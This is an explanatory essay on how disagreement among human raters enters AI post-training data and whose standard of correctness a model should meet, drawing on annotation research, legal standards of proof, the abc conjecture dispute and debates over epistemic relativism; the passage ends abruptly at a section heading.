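# Whose standards of correctness an AI model should be trained to meet when raters disagree

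## What raters disagree about

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of existing text. In post-training, developers use demonstrations of good answers, ratings or rewards to make it answer questions instead of merely continuing them. Much of post-training relies on human judgment. A rater, called an "annotator" in many papers, is a person who labels, scores or compares items to produce data for training or testing a model.

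Raters often disagree, and two people who accept the same facts can still reach opposite verdicts on whether an answer to a medical question is correct. Developers usually want a single target to train towards, but the model then answers everyone, including people who would have sided with the outvoted rater. Whose standard of correctness the model should meet is partly a technical question, because different ways of collecting and combining ratings handle disagreement differently. It is also a political and philosophical question about who has a claim to decide. It helps to know first what the raters disagree about, which the ratings seldom show.

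### How ratings reach a model

The simplest rating is a label: a rater picks a category for an item, such as "true" or "offensive". *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in large projects, two or three experts typically label each item and an adjudicator then settles on a single gold label, which later users treat as correct. Crowds of paid non-experts are a cheaper alternative. The gold label can be one that most raters didn't choose. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives an example from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five raters read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. The dataset's makers kept any emotion that at least two raters had chosen, so the comment's only tag was "approval", which two of the five had picked.

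Open-ended answers may not fit any sensible category. Developers then ask for a preference comparison, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, describe these comparisons as the usual data for post-training, and criticize the major public datasets for either using one rater per comparison or merging several raters' choices into one.

People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on raters' comparisons to score new answers. Post-training then pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. If developers merge the comparisons beforehand, the reward model's training data doesn't show that any raters disagreed.

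A grader marks a model's output automatically. It may run tests on code, compare an answer with a reference answer, or apply a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. It still depends on human judgment, because a person writes the tests or criteria beforehand and can get them wrong. Kucharski mentions CORE-Bench, a test for AI systems, where errors in the human-made grading lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score until they were corrected.

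### What "verified" can mean

In several of these routes, raters need a standard for judging whether something is correct. A verification standard specifies what evidence is admissible, what procedure must check it, and what threshold it must reach before a claim counts as correct. For instance, a newspaper might admit only first-hand testimony, require a reporter to call each witness and an editor to read the notes, and print the claim once two witnesses agree. Another newspaper could accept the same evidence and follow the same procedure but require a different number of witnesses.

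Courts use different standards of proof in civil and criminal cases. In common-law countries, a civil claimant generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not (the "preponderance of the evidence", or "balance of probabilities"), while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted the former American football player O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the death of one of the victims, Ronald Goldman. The second jury heard evidence that the first had not, including Simpson's own testimony, but the two verdicts would be compatible even on identical evidence. Jurors who thought him 80 per cent likely to be guilty could reasonably acquit him in the criminal trial and find him liable in the civil one.

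The usual justification for the gap is the harm that mistakes do. In *In re Winship* (1970), a decision of the United States Supreme Court on the criminal standard, Justice Harlan argued that convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go, whereas in a civil suit over money an error either way is about equally bad. Suppose a wrongful conviction is L times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and p is the probability of guilt. The expected harm is L(1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so convicting does less harm only when p is greater than L/(L + 1). This threshold is one half when L = 1 and about 91 per cent when L = 10, the ratio in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Judges generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt, so the formula is a reconstruction of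 the reasoning and not a rule of law. By the same reasoning, two raters could agree on the evidence, and even on the probability, and still disagree about whether "verified" applies because they fear different errors.

People can also disagree about procedure, even in mathematics, where everyone accepts the same kind of evidence. The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that share no prime factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b or c. Usually c is smaller than d. For 3 + 4 = 7, for example, d is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where d is 6. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy c > d^(1+ε).

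In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. It ran to about 1,000 pages and rested on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had spent some twenty years developing alone. Three months later, in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) argued that he had not proved anything yet. She held that an argument becomes a proof only when it convinces other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

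Two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, worked through Mochizuki's argument and concluded that it had a serious gap that nobody could repair. They travelled to Japan to discuss it with him. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, the three could not agree, and Mochizuki replied that the pair were equating distinct objects. In 2020 two of his colleagues announced that the *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a Kyoto journal with Mochizuki as its chief editor, would publish the proof, and it appeared there in 2021. The blog post *Latest on abc*, written on the day of the announcement, called it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. The post also quotes the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, who had spent years trying to check the work and thought that opinion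 in the field had barely changed since 2018.

The disagreement has not changed much since then. Most of the field still considers the conjecture open and the theory faulty, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, and few experts now want to discuss the matter in public. People also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. O'Neil put it on the author, but Asahi Shimbun's *間違い見つけたら1.4億円 「未来からやって来た数学理論」の正体* describes a million-dollar prize, reported in 2023, for anyone who could prove the theory wrong.

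Mochizuki's group is now trying a third procedure, which is to translate the theory into Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted piece of software checks every logical step of a proof. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out a five-stage plan for the translation. It reports that the work is in the early, "skeletal" part of the first stage and that the code is not yet fit for public release. This stage covers the inference from one theorem to its corollary, the passage that has drawn most of the public attention. Finishing it would show that the corollary follows from the theorem, but proving abc would take further work.

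Machine checking can settle a question quickly when the code is complete. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as some 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Within about a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had run it through several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The people who checked this proof trusted it although none of them had read it through, whereas most specialists have not accepted the other result, which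 a refereed journal endorsed.

The abc case is only partly a disagreement about standards. Scholze, Stix and Mochizuki all hold that a proof must have no gaps, but they disagree about whether a particular step has one. Standards matter when people outside the dispute judge whether the conjecture "has been proved". A rater who goes by publication in a refereed journal will say yes, while one who goes by acceptance among number theorists will say no, even though both have understood the facts correctly.

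### Five sources of disagreement

Different standards are one reason why ratings diverge. There are at least four others, and they call for different responses.

Some disagreements are slips, in which a rater misreads the question, clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention. A slip will probably not recur if the rater sees the item again some days later, without the earlier answer. Developers can also include a few items on which nobody could reasonably differ and check who gets them wrong. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several quality checks. But an apparent error may not be a slip. The paper also cites a study of Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

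Other items are ambiguous. Uma and colleagues give a dialogue about freight trains in which one speaker wants engine E2 hooked up to a boxcar at Elmira and then says to "send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar. The boxcar becomes the likelier reading only several lines later, when the speaker wants it filled with oranges. Supplying the missing context resolves a case like this. Where no further context exists, showing each rater the other reading is often enough to test for ambiguity, because raters tend to concede that the other reading is possible when the ambiguity is real.

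Raters also disagree when the instructions are vague, even if the item itself is clear. Whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird" depends on what the labels are for, and raters often don't know that. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, in which over two-thirds believed that knowing a task's purpose would help them with confusing items. The purpose can also change the answer. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters were less willing to judge that an outfit broke a dress code than to report that it had the features the code banned. To test whether vague instructions are causing disagreement, researchers can rewrite them, state the purpose, and have people rate again. In machine translation, at least, more detailed instructions raised agreement.

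Raters who understand the task can also disagree because their values differ and they want different things from an answer. Xu and colleagues show a comparison in which someone asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One answer goes straight to the ingredients, the other opens with some friendly remarks, and two raters disagree about which is better. If they give reasons, those will be about what they like or care about, since nothing is ambiguous and no fact is in dispute.

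Differences in verification standards are easy to confuse with differences in values. In another comparison from the same paper, two raters again split, this time over two answers to whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One answer was a flat no, and the other was that the question is open. Xu and colleagues classify this as a difference in "content preference", which may be right, since some readers simply like a direct answer. But the rater who chose the flat no might instead have a lower threshold for treating a philosophical claim as settled. Asking raters for their reasons helps, but asking what finding would change their verdict probably helps more. Someone applying a standard can usually name such a finding (a controlled trial, a referee's report, a machine-checked proof), whereas evidence won't change a preference for short answers.

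None of these tests is decisive. A rater asked to justify a slip may well make up a reason, and one disagreement can have several causes. Xu and colleagues concede that separating error from legitimate variation remains hard in practice, and that raters' written reasons only partly solve the problem. Demographic data are a poor substitute for asking raters for their reasons. One study that Fleisig and colleagues review found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each modelled on its own, did not predict disagreement well on a hate-speech task.

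### The remedy example

An invented case makes it easier to follow one disagreement through the whole process. The claim is that a traditional remedy relieves a certain condition. Practitioners have used it for generations and have kept records of its use. Controlled trials, which compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not, have not confirmed that it works. Ten raters know all this and do not dispute any of it. They see three answers to the question whether the remedy works:

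- Answer A: there is no good evidence that it works.
- Answer B: it works.
- Answer C: long use supports it, but trials have not confirmed it.

| Raters | Evidence they accept | Ranking, best first | Is the claim verified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Controlled trials only | A, C, B | No |
| Four | Controlled trials and long documented practice | C, B, A | Yes |

The example is set up so that the ten raters differ only on the first part of a verification standard, the admissible evidence. None of them made a mistake, so a second round of rating would give the same table. The six put A first because, on their standard, long use is not evidence. They still prefer C to B because C at least mentions the missing confirmation. The four put A last because it denies the existence of evidence they consider good, and they prefer C to B because C tells the reader what kind of evidence there is. All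 ten therefore rank C above B, and six rank A above both.

### From noise to information

For a long time developers treated every disagreement between raters as a fault in the data. Xu and colleagues date this habit to the period before the 1990s, when domain experts labelled text for narrow technical tasks and everyone assumed that each item had one correct answer. Crowdsourcing later brought in many more raters and made disagreement much more visible. The most common response, which Uma and colleagues trace to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979, was to assume that each item has a single true label, treat the raters as noisy instruments, and estimate that label statistically from their answers.

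Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked that assumption in *Truth is a lie* (2015), a paper on what they called the myths of human annotation. Uma and colleagues sum up their position as "disagreement is signal, not noise", meaning that a split among raters carries information about the item that a model can learn from. In 2022 Barbara Plank named disagreement that is not due to mistakes "human label variation". Xu and colleagues reproduce an example in which a hundred people judged whether the sentence "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from one stating that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two answered that it follows, 17 that it might or might not, and one that it contradicts the first sentence. A gold label would record only the majority answer, omitting the information that the inference is a bit loose.

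Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank herself have since gone further. If disagreement matters only because it makes models better, developers may drop it whenever it stops doing so. They want developers to preserve it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and its case is strongest for the cocktail recipes and less obvious for the remedy. The four raters who call the claim verified think the evidence is good enough, and the six think they are mistaken, so the dispute is not about taste. Preserving both verdicts as "values" already assumes an answer to whether one standard of evidence can be better than another.

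An older view, which Fleisig and colleagues criticise, holds that disagreement mostly signals a confusing task or poor raters, and that the remedy is better design. Some researchers have proposed leaving heavily disputed items out of test sets. The Phrase Detectives corpus, where people mark what words like "it" refer to, offers some support for this view. In it, 64.3 per cent of items contain disagreement, but Uma and colleagues report that ambiguity accounts for only 12.6 per cent of those.

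Better design does not remove all disagreement, even on simple tasks. Plank and two colleagues found in 2014 that experts and non-experts disagreed among themselves over the same cases, for instance whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and that increasingly detailed guidelines did not eliminate the hard cases. Plain mistakes don't seem to explain most disagreements in preference data either. In two datasets that Xu and colleagues cite, fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were pure error.

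The remedy question is underspecified because it doesn't tell raters what "verified" means. Defining the word in the instructions would make their answers agree without changing anyone's mind about the remedy, but whoever writes the definition picks one group's standard over the other's. All ten raters will answer no if "verified" is defined as "confirmed by controlled trials", and yes if it is defined as "supported by trials or by long documented practice".

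## Whether one standard of evidence can be right for everyone

Somebody has to define "verified", and the raters whose standard is rejected will want to know why. The developer can give them a reason if one standard of evidence is better than another for everybody. But if standards are only the customs of different communities, the developer can at most offer a fair way of choosing between them, and the question becomes whether that choice is legitimate.

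Objectivists think that some standards track the truth better than others, whoever uses them. Epistemic relativists think that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system of norms, and that no system is more correct than its rivals. Tanesini (2017), in *Epistemic relativism*, distinguishes a descriptive reading of relativism, on which individuals hold themselves to different standards, from a normative one, on which no standard has authority over everyone. The ten raters in the remedy example hold different standards, but that doesn't show that neither standard is better.

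### The case for each side

The objectivist argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whether a claim about the world is true does not depend on the standard by which anyone judges it.
2. Standards differ in how often the claims that pass them are true.
3. People check claims because they want to believe true ones and avoid false ones.
4. So one standard can be better than another for everybody who checks claims, including people who reject it.

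Suppose 70 of every 100 patients with the condition recover within a month whatever they take. A practitioner who gives the remedy to 100 patients will record 70 recoveries, just as she would if the remedy had caused them all. A controlled trial will show 70 recoveries per hundred with or without the remedy. Someone who has never heard of controlled trials can follow this reasoning, and it gives the four raters who accept long practice a reason to trust records less. It does not show that the other six are right to give records no weight. If patients almost never recovered untreated, 70 recorded recoveries would be strong evidence, and a trial that was too small or used the wrong dose could miss a real effect. An objectivist can therefore think both groups of raters have the wrong standard.

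The argument also covers only part of a verification standard. An objectivist thinks that how strongly a given piece of evidence supports a given claim is the same for everyone. She can still let the threshold for accepting a claim depend on how harmful each kind of error is, as courts do.

Relativists usually start from the difficulty of defending a standard to someone who doesn't already share it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* lists three traditional routes to their view: ancient sceptical puzzles about where justification could ever stop, disagreements that nothing seems able to settle, and systems of thought with no common measure. An argument from circularity draws on all of them:

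1. Anyone who argues that one standard is better than another has to use some standard in doing so.
2. If she uses the standard in dispute, she argues in a circle.
3. If she uses a further standard, her opponent can ask her to defend that one, and the problem returns.
4. So nobody can show that their standard is better without assuming it.
5. So no standard is better than any other, except by the lights of some standard.

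### Bellarmine and Galileo

The usual illustration is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine over whether the earth moves round the sun. Galileo relied on his telescope observations. Bellarmine defended the older picture partly by quoting the Bible, including Solomon's words about the sun rising, setting and hurrying back to its place. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the philosopher Richard Rorty refused to call Bellarmine illogical or unscientific. As Kusch explains in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, Rorty held that the two men had different "grids" for deciding what counted as evidence about the planets, and that no considerations available at the time could decide between the grids. He thought the quarrel did not differ in kind from the political one between Kerensky and Lenin in 1917, and that it is an accident of history if people now find Galileo's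 grid more rational.

Paul Boghossian, the best-known critic of this argument, answered in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) that the grids were not so different. Bellarmine presumably looked at the sky to find out whether it was cloudy. If he trusted his eyes about clouds and scripture about planets, he needed a reason for treating the two differently, and without one his system was arbitrary and open to criticism. If he had a reason, he probably thought there was ordinary evidence that God had dictated the Bible. In that case he and Galileo shared their basic principles (trust observation, accept what follows from it, prefer the best explanation) and could argue about whether that evidence was any good.

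Markus Seidel later tried to strengthen this reply by suggesting that trusting scripture and trusting physics textbooks are both cases of trusting books that suitable experts rate as reliable. Kusch objects that sharing principles this general no longer shows that two systems are alike. The objection seems right, and it applies to the raters too. All ten would agree to "believe what good evidence supports", but that would not resolve their disagreement.

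Kusch also thinks that Boghossian has the history wrong. Galileo, like Bellarmine, accepted the authority of scripture. Both held that a biblical passage needed a figurative reading if it seemed to contradict something reason had demonstrated about nature, and that scripture settled matters that could never be demonstrated. They disagreed about claims that had not been demonstrated but might be later. Bellarmine wanted to keep the literal reading in the meantime, while Galileo did not want it to prejudge the question. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, likewise argue that Boghossian distorts the symmetry between the two sides.

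The corrected history doesn't support Rorty much either. Galileo and Bellarmine agreed on what a proof would achieve but disagreed about who had to produce it. Bellarmine wrote in 1615 that if someone truly demonstrated the earth's motion, theologians would have to reconsider how they read the biblical passages that seemed to contradict it. Outsiders to the abc dispute also disagree about who has to produce the proof.

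### Testing the circularity argument

A better example for the relativist is one where two people share less. Kusch takes his from the philosopher William Alston, who defended the principle that people to whom God seems to be speaking have some justification for believing that he is. Alston conceded that nobody can prove such experiences reliable without relying on them. But nobody can do that for eyesight either, because every check on eyesight involves looking at something.

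Alston's comparison supports step 4 of the argument, and that step may well be true. The problem is the inference from step 4 to step 5. If two people in a sealed room each have a clock and the clocks differ, they may have no way to find out which one is right. Still, at most one of the clocks shows the correct time.

Circular tests are also more informative than the argument implies, because a standard can fail its own test. Suppose a village trusts a diviner who announces every spring which fields will flood. The villagers also trust their eyes, so if they see the wrong fields flood year after year, they have reason, by their own standards, to stop listening to him. Such a failure is informative even though passing may prove little, since a book can easily pass its own test by including the claim that it is infallible. Boghossian's own answer in *Fear of Knowledge* was that people may keep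 using their standard, despite the circularity, until they have a genuine reason to doubt it. Meeting a community with a rival standard and visibly better science could be such a reason.

Steps 1 to 4 still leave objectivists with the awkward result that someone can have the better standard but no argument that her opponent is bound to accept.

The oldest reply to relativism is to apply the view to itself. If "all justification is relative" is justified for everyone, it is false, and if it is justified only relative to the relativist's own norms, people with other norms don't have to accept it. A relativist can accept the second option and say she is addressing people who share her norms. That avoids contradiction but leaves her with no argument against an objectivist.

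Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, develops a more exact version. He breaks relativism into three theses: there are no absolute facts about what a piece of information justifies; a person who says "this evidence justifies that belief" can at best mean that it does so according to the system she accepts; and there are many fundamentally different systems, none more correct than the others. Accepting a system most naturally means believing its principles, for example that a medical claim is justified if and only if controlled trials support it. But this principle states without qualification when a belief is justified, and the relativist thinks no such statement is true, so she would have to accept principles she considers untrue.

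Boghossian considers two ways out. The first is that the principles are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than…", but nobody can believe an incomplete sentence. The second is that they are commands, such as "when trials support a claim, believe it!" He objects that evidence often permits a belief without requiring it, and a command cannot express permission. The philosopher Gideon Rosen defended the second view by proposing that a person accepts a command as a rule of evidence when she follows it because she thinks it leads to true beliefs, and would drop it if it didn't. Boghossian replies that this concedes his point. If a rule is correct when it is reliable, someone who accepts her own rule has to think that a conflicting rule is unreliable, so she can't also call it equally correct.

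Rosen's description fits the raters well. The four who accept long practice would probably say that practitioners tend to abandon remedies that fail. The other six would say that records without a comparison group are misleading. Both are claims about reliability, and either could be false. The relativist translation fits the raters less well. All ten accept the sentence "By the trials-only standard, the claim is not verified" and its counterpart for long practice, so if that were all they meant, they would have nothing to disagree about. John MacFarlane's newer relativism tries to avoid this result. On his view, a sentence about what someone knows has one meaning, but whether it is true depends on the standards of the person assessing it. Boghossian's objections may not apply to views of this kind. The reviewer of Boghossian's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the critique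 powerful but noted that it concentrates on one Rorty-inspired version of relativism.

### Rational convergence

Researchers mostly from Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, have since brought Rorty's ideas to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work in the field depends on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This axiom holds that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up with the same beliefs and values. They propose to do without it, comparing it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

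Leibo and colleagues drop the axiom for questions of both value and fact, whereas many people would keep it for questions of fact. Communities settle arguments by repeatable tests, deduction, sacred texts, the word of elders or common deliberation, and Leibo and colleagues treat these epistemic norms as being as culturally contingent as any other norms. Their evidence is that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, and that people everywhere depend on inherited knowledge without understanding why it works.

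In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) take this further by modelling a person as something like a language model, who acts by completing patterns learned from a culture. On their account, a thought counts as rational when it is a probable completion given the situation and the community's epistemic norms, which the community enforces through rewards and punishments. Economists, for instance, reject papers that violate the axioms of expected utility. They also cite studies of the Hadza, whose expert bow makers produce highly effective weapons but did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most of those asked to justify their choices said things like "it is the Hadza way".

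This is good evidence for the descriptive claim, and it should make the six raters more cautious about dismissing a tradition because its practitioners can't explain it. It is weaker support for the normative claim. A Hadza hunter and a visiting physicist can agree on whether a bow brings down game, so the tradition deserves trust because it passes a test that outsiders recognise. Traditions also preserve things that don't work. Leibo and colleagues themselves cite research by Derex and others indicating that social learning preserves useless theories along with useful ones.

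The 2025 paper generally rejects the distinction between fact and opinion, but it still separates disagreements that better information and deliberation might resolve from those caused by incompatible values or worldviews. The 2026 paper concedes that successful prediction can reinforce an epistemic norm, particularly in societies whose norms have come to rely on feedback from the "non-human" world, as scientific norms do.

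Together these restore much of the distinction. There are still questions on which information can bring people closer to agreement and some norms lead to better results in the physical world than others, and that is most of what people ordinarily mean by a question of fact. Leibo and colleagues can still argue that heeding those results is itself a cultural choice, but it is hard to find a community that ignores them when it comes to illness, harvests or floods. Whether the remedy works is a question of fact in this sense, since all ten raters presumably care whether patients get better. Claims about what a soul is, another of the paper's examples, have no outcome that both sides could observe.

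Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism and call their position "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism". They say that norms vary but that researchers can rigorously study how societies learn, adapt and settle conflicts. When they posted the essay on a forum, one reader objected that some practices are moral atrocities however central a community considers them. Another pointed out that biology, as well as society, shapes people's values. Leibo and colleagues replied to the second reader that all theories are wrong in some way and that the only test of a theory is whether it is useful.

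But whether a theory is useful is also a question of fact. The 2025 paper predicts that AI systems which ignore moral diversity will provoke resistance, erode trust and destabilise institutions. That warning matters to a developer only if it is true even of people who don't share the authors' norms. The pragmatist advice to proceed as if fundamental disagreements will last is sound enough. But an objectivist could follow it while still believing that one side has the better standard, so it gives no reason to treat two standards as equally good.

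### Averaging between peers

If neither side can convince the other, perhaps each should move some way towards the other's view. Philosophers have studied this mainly for epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In David Christensen's example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should become much less confident. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defended a general rule, the equal-weight view, that a peer's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own. Otherwise, he argued, a person could conclude that she was the better judge merely because she had disagreed with her peer many times.

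Averaging is the simplest way to apply the rule. If one rater gives a claim a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.9 and her peer gives it 0.3, both move to (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6.

Defenders of steadfast views deny that disagreement always requires such a move. Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that what people should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If it supports 0.9, the rater at 0.9 has reasoned well and her peer has not, and averaging their answers gives weight to the peer's mistake. Kelly later softened this view, allowing that a peer's opinion is also evidence, which counts alongside the original evidence without replacing it. The difficulty is that a person who has reasoned badly usually feels just as sure of having reasoned well as someone who has.

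The equal-weight view works best when the disagreement may come from a mistake. Suppose both raters read the same trial report and one of them misread a table. It is sensible for both to stay at 0.6 until they check. After that, neither will have a reason to stay there, and they will probably both move to near 0.9 or both to near 0.3.

The average means something different when the two raters dispute the standard of evidence. Suppose both think that the trials alone support a credence of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. One gives the records of long practice no weight and stays at 0.3. The other lets the records multiply the odds by 21, which brings her to 9 to 1, or a credence of 0.9. The average, 0.6, is odds of 3 to 2, which implies that the records multiply the odds by 3.5, a figure neither rater has argued for. Now suppose a second remedy has equally good records but weaker trials, which alone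 support only 0.1. The same two standards give 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 0.4, and the implied multiplier is 6. Averaging therefore doesn't give the raters a new shared standard of evidence, because the weight it implies for equally good records changes from one case to the next.

A better defence of 0.6 is that somebody who thinks one of the two standards is right, and gives each a probability of one half, should believe the claim to degree 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. A relativist can't use this defence, because she thinks there is no fact about which standard is right, and so nothing to be unsure about. An objectivist can, but she needs a reason to give the standards equal probability. The natural reason would be that they have equally good track records, but the raters will disagree about that too, since each group counts successes by its own standard.

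Elga saw a related limit to the equal-weight view. He observed that two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected moral and factual questions, so neither has grounds to think the other equally likely to be right. Since neither considers the other a peer, the view doesn't require them to compromise. Another problem is that the view seems to require its defenders to move halfway towards peers who reject it. In a later paper, Elga accepted that disagreements about the view itself had to be an exception.

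### Deep disagreement and the choice of experts

Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that ordinary arguments work because the parties share a large background of beliefs and ways of settling questions. When people dispute that background, as he thought they did over abortion and affirmative action, giving reasons no longer helps, and only other kinds of persuasion are left. Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that people in this position can still respond rationally by suspending judgment.

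Fogelin's account probably applies to fewer disputes over evidence than it first seems to. The ten raters all trust eyewitnesses to ordinary events, can count recoveries, and want the same result for the patient. They could check how often long records of other remedies agreed with later trials. A high rate of agreement would count against the six raters' view, and a low rate against the four's. Someone who thought long practice confers authority regardless of what happens to patients would be in deep disagreement with the six, but the example does not describe such a person.

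Developers often can't judge the evidence themselves, so they also have to decide which experts to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the number of other experts on each side, the views of people who assess experts (including those who award credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and track records.

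Most of the signs a novice can use to judge experts are weaker than they look when the experts hold different standards. A novice can notice who leaves objections unanswered, but a fluent speaker may win the exchange and still be wrong. Agreement among many experts counts only if they judge independently, and Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Credentials come from people who already hold the standard in question, so a college of traditional practitioners will certify traditional practitioners and a medical faculty will certify people who run trials.

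Track records can let a novice judge experts without sharing their expertise, because some predictions are easier to check than to make. In Goldman's example, a novice who couldn't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. Medicine has many results that novices can check, though interpreting them may require a comparison group. Other fields have few. A novice who wants to know whether Mochizuki proved the abc conjecture has no such prediction to check and must rely on the number and independence of the experts on each side, at least until someone finishes formalizing the proof in Lean.

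### What a correct moral label records

Premise 1 of the objectivist argument concerned claims about the world, and philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are claims of this kind. Suppose ten raters judge a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, and seven label it "wrong" and three "not wrong". The meaning of "correct" for these labels depends on what moral judgments are.

For a moral realist, a label is like a measurement of whether the lie is wrong, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If the raters disagree, some of them are mistaken, and it could be the seven in the majority. Their number is at best evidence that they are right. A realist would like to give more weight to the better judges, but can't use Goldman's most useful test for identifying them, which is whether their predictions come true. No moral theory predicts anything like an eclipse, which anyone can check.

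Moral relativists think that an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral code. If they are right, all ten labels may be true, each relative to its rater's code, and a dataset that records "wrong" without the moral code leaves out part of what the rater said.

Expressivists, from A. J. Ayer in the 1930s to Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard more recently, hold that a moral judgment primarily expresses an attitude. On this view, the seven disapprove of the lie and the three don't. Modern expressivists also call moral judgments true, but they regard this as endorsing the attitude. A developer who marks "wrong" as the gold label would therefore be expressing the same disapproval as the seven.

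Constructivists say that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce. In John Rawls's work, for example, they are the principles that people would agree to under fair conditions. A vote by ten paid raters who have a minute for each item is unlikely to be such a procedure, so its result is weak evidence of the correct label unless someone can argue that the raters' conditions were close enough to the ideal ones. None of these theories makes a label correct simply because most raters chose it. The closest view is a form of relativism that treats the raters as the relevant community and the majority's judgments as its moral code, but developers who use majority labels for moral questions rarely defend that view.

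Even a realist, whose view may seem the most favorable of the four to a single gold label, can doubt that moral truths form one consistent set. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, starts from the way factual truths support one another. Anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris, and if two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. He then sets out the arguments of value pluralists, who think that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by nature, as truthfulness and kindness can, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. On this view, two conflicting beliefs about what one ought to do may both be true. Acting on one doesn't show that the other was an error, and a person may still regret going against it. Someone who tells a friend a kind lie, for example, may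 rightly feel that she owes the friend something for it.

If so, conflicting moral labels need not mean that any rater got something wrong, and a pipeline that filters its data for consistency can delete something true. Queloz makes this criticism of a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and kept only a consistent set. His argument depends on pluralism. Utilitarians, who measure everything by its contribution to welfare or the satisfaction of preferences, deny that the conflicts are irreducible, and so do many followers of Kant. The labels may also be less inconsistent than they seem. "In view of honesty she should not lie" and "in view of kindness she should" don't contradict each other, since each mentions only one consideration. Raters contradict each other only when they give conflicting overall verdicts.

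In most labelling tasks raters give an overall verdict, and Queloz's second point applies to these verdicts. Weighing honesty against kindness requires judging how important each is, and he thinks the person who has to act must make that judgment herself. Two raters could agree on every consideration and still reach different verdicts, and neither verdict would determine what a third person should do. In the remedy example, the ten raters can have different values and thresholds, but whether the remedy relieves the condition in the same patients doesn't depend on who is asking.

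## Choosing the raters and writing their instructions

The remedy's label in the dataset depends on which raters the developer hires. If the developer happened to hire only the six who insist on trials, the label would be a unanimous "not verified", whereas hiring only the other four would produce a unanimous "verified", and in either case the developer would see no sign of a dispute.

The developer has to choose raters and tell them whether to apply a given rule or use their own judgment. Those instructions determine who is suitable, because raters have to understand a rule to apply it, but if they are giving their own opinions, they have to be representative of some larger group.

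### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

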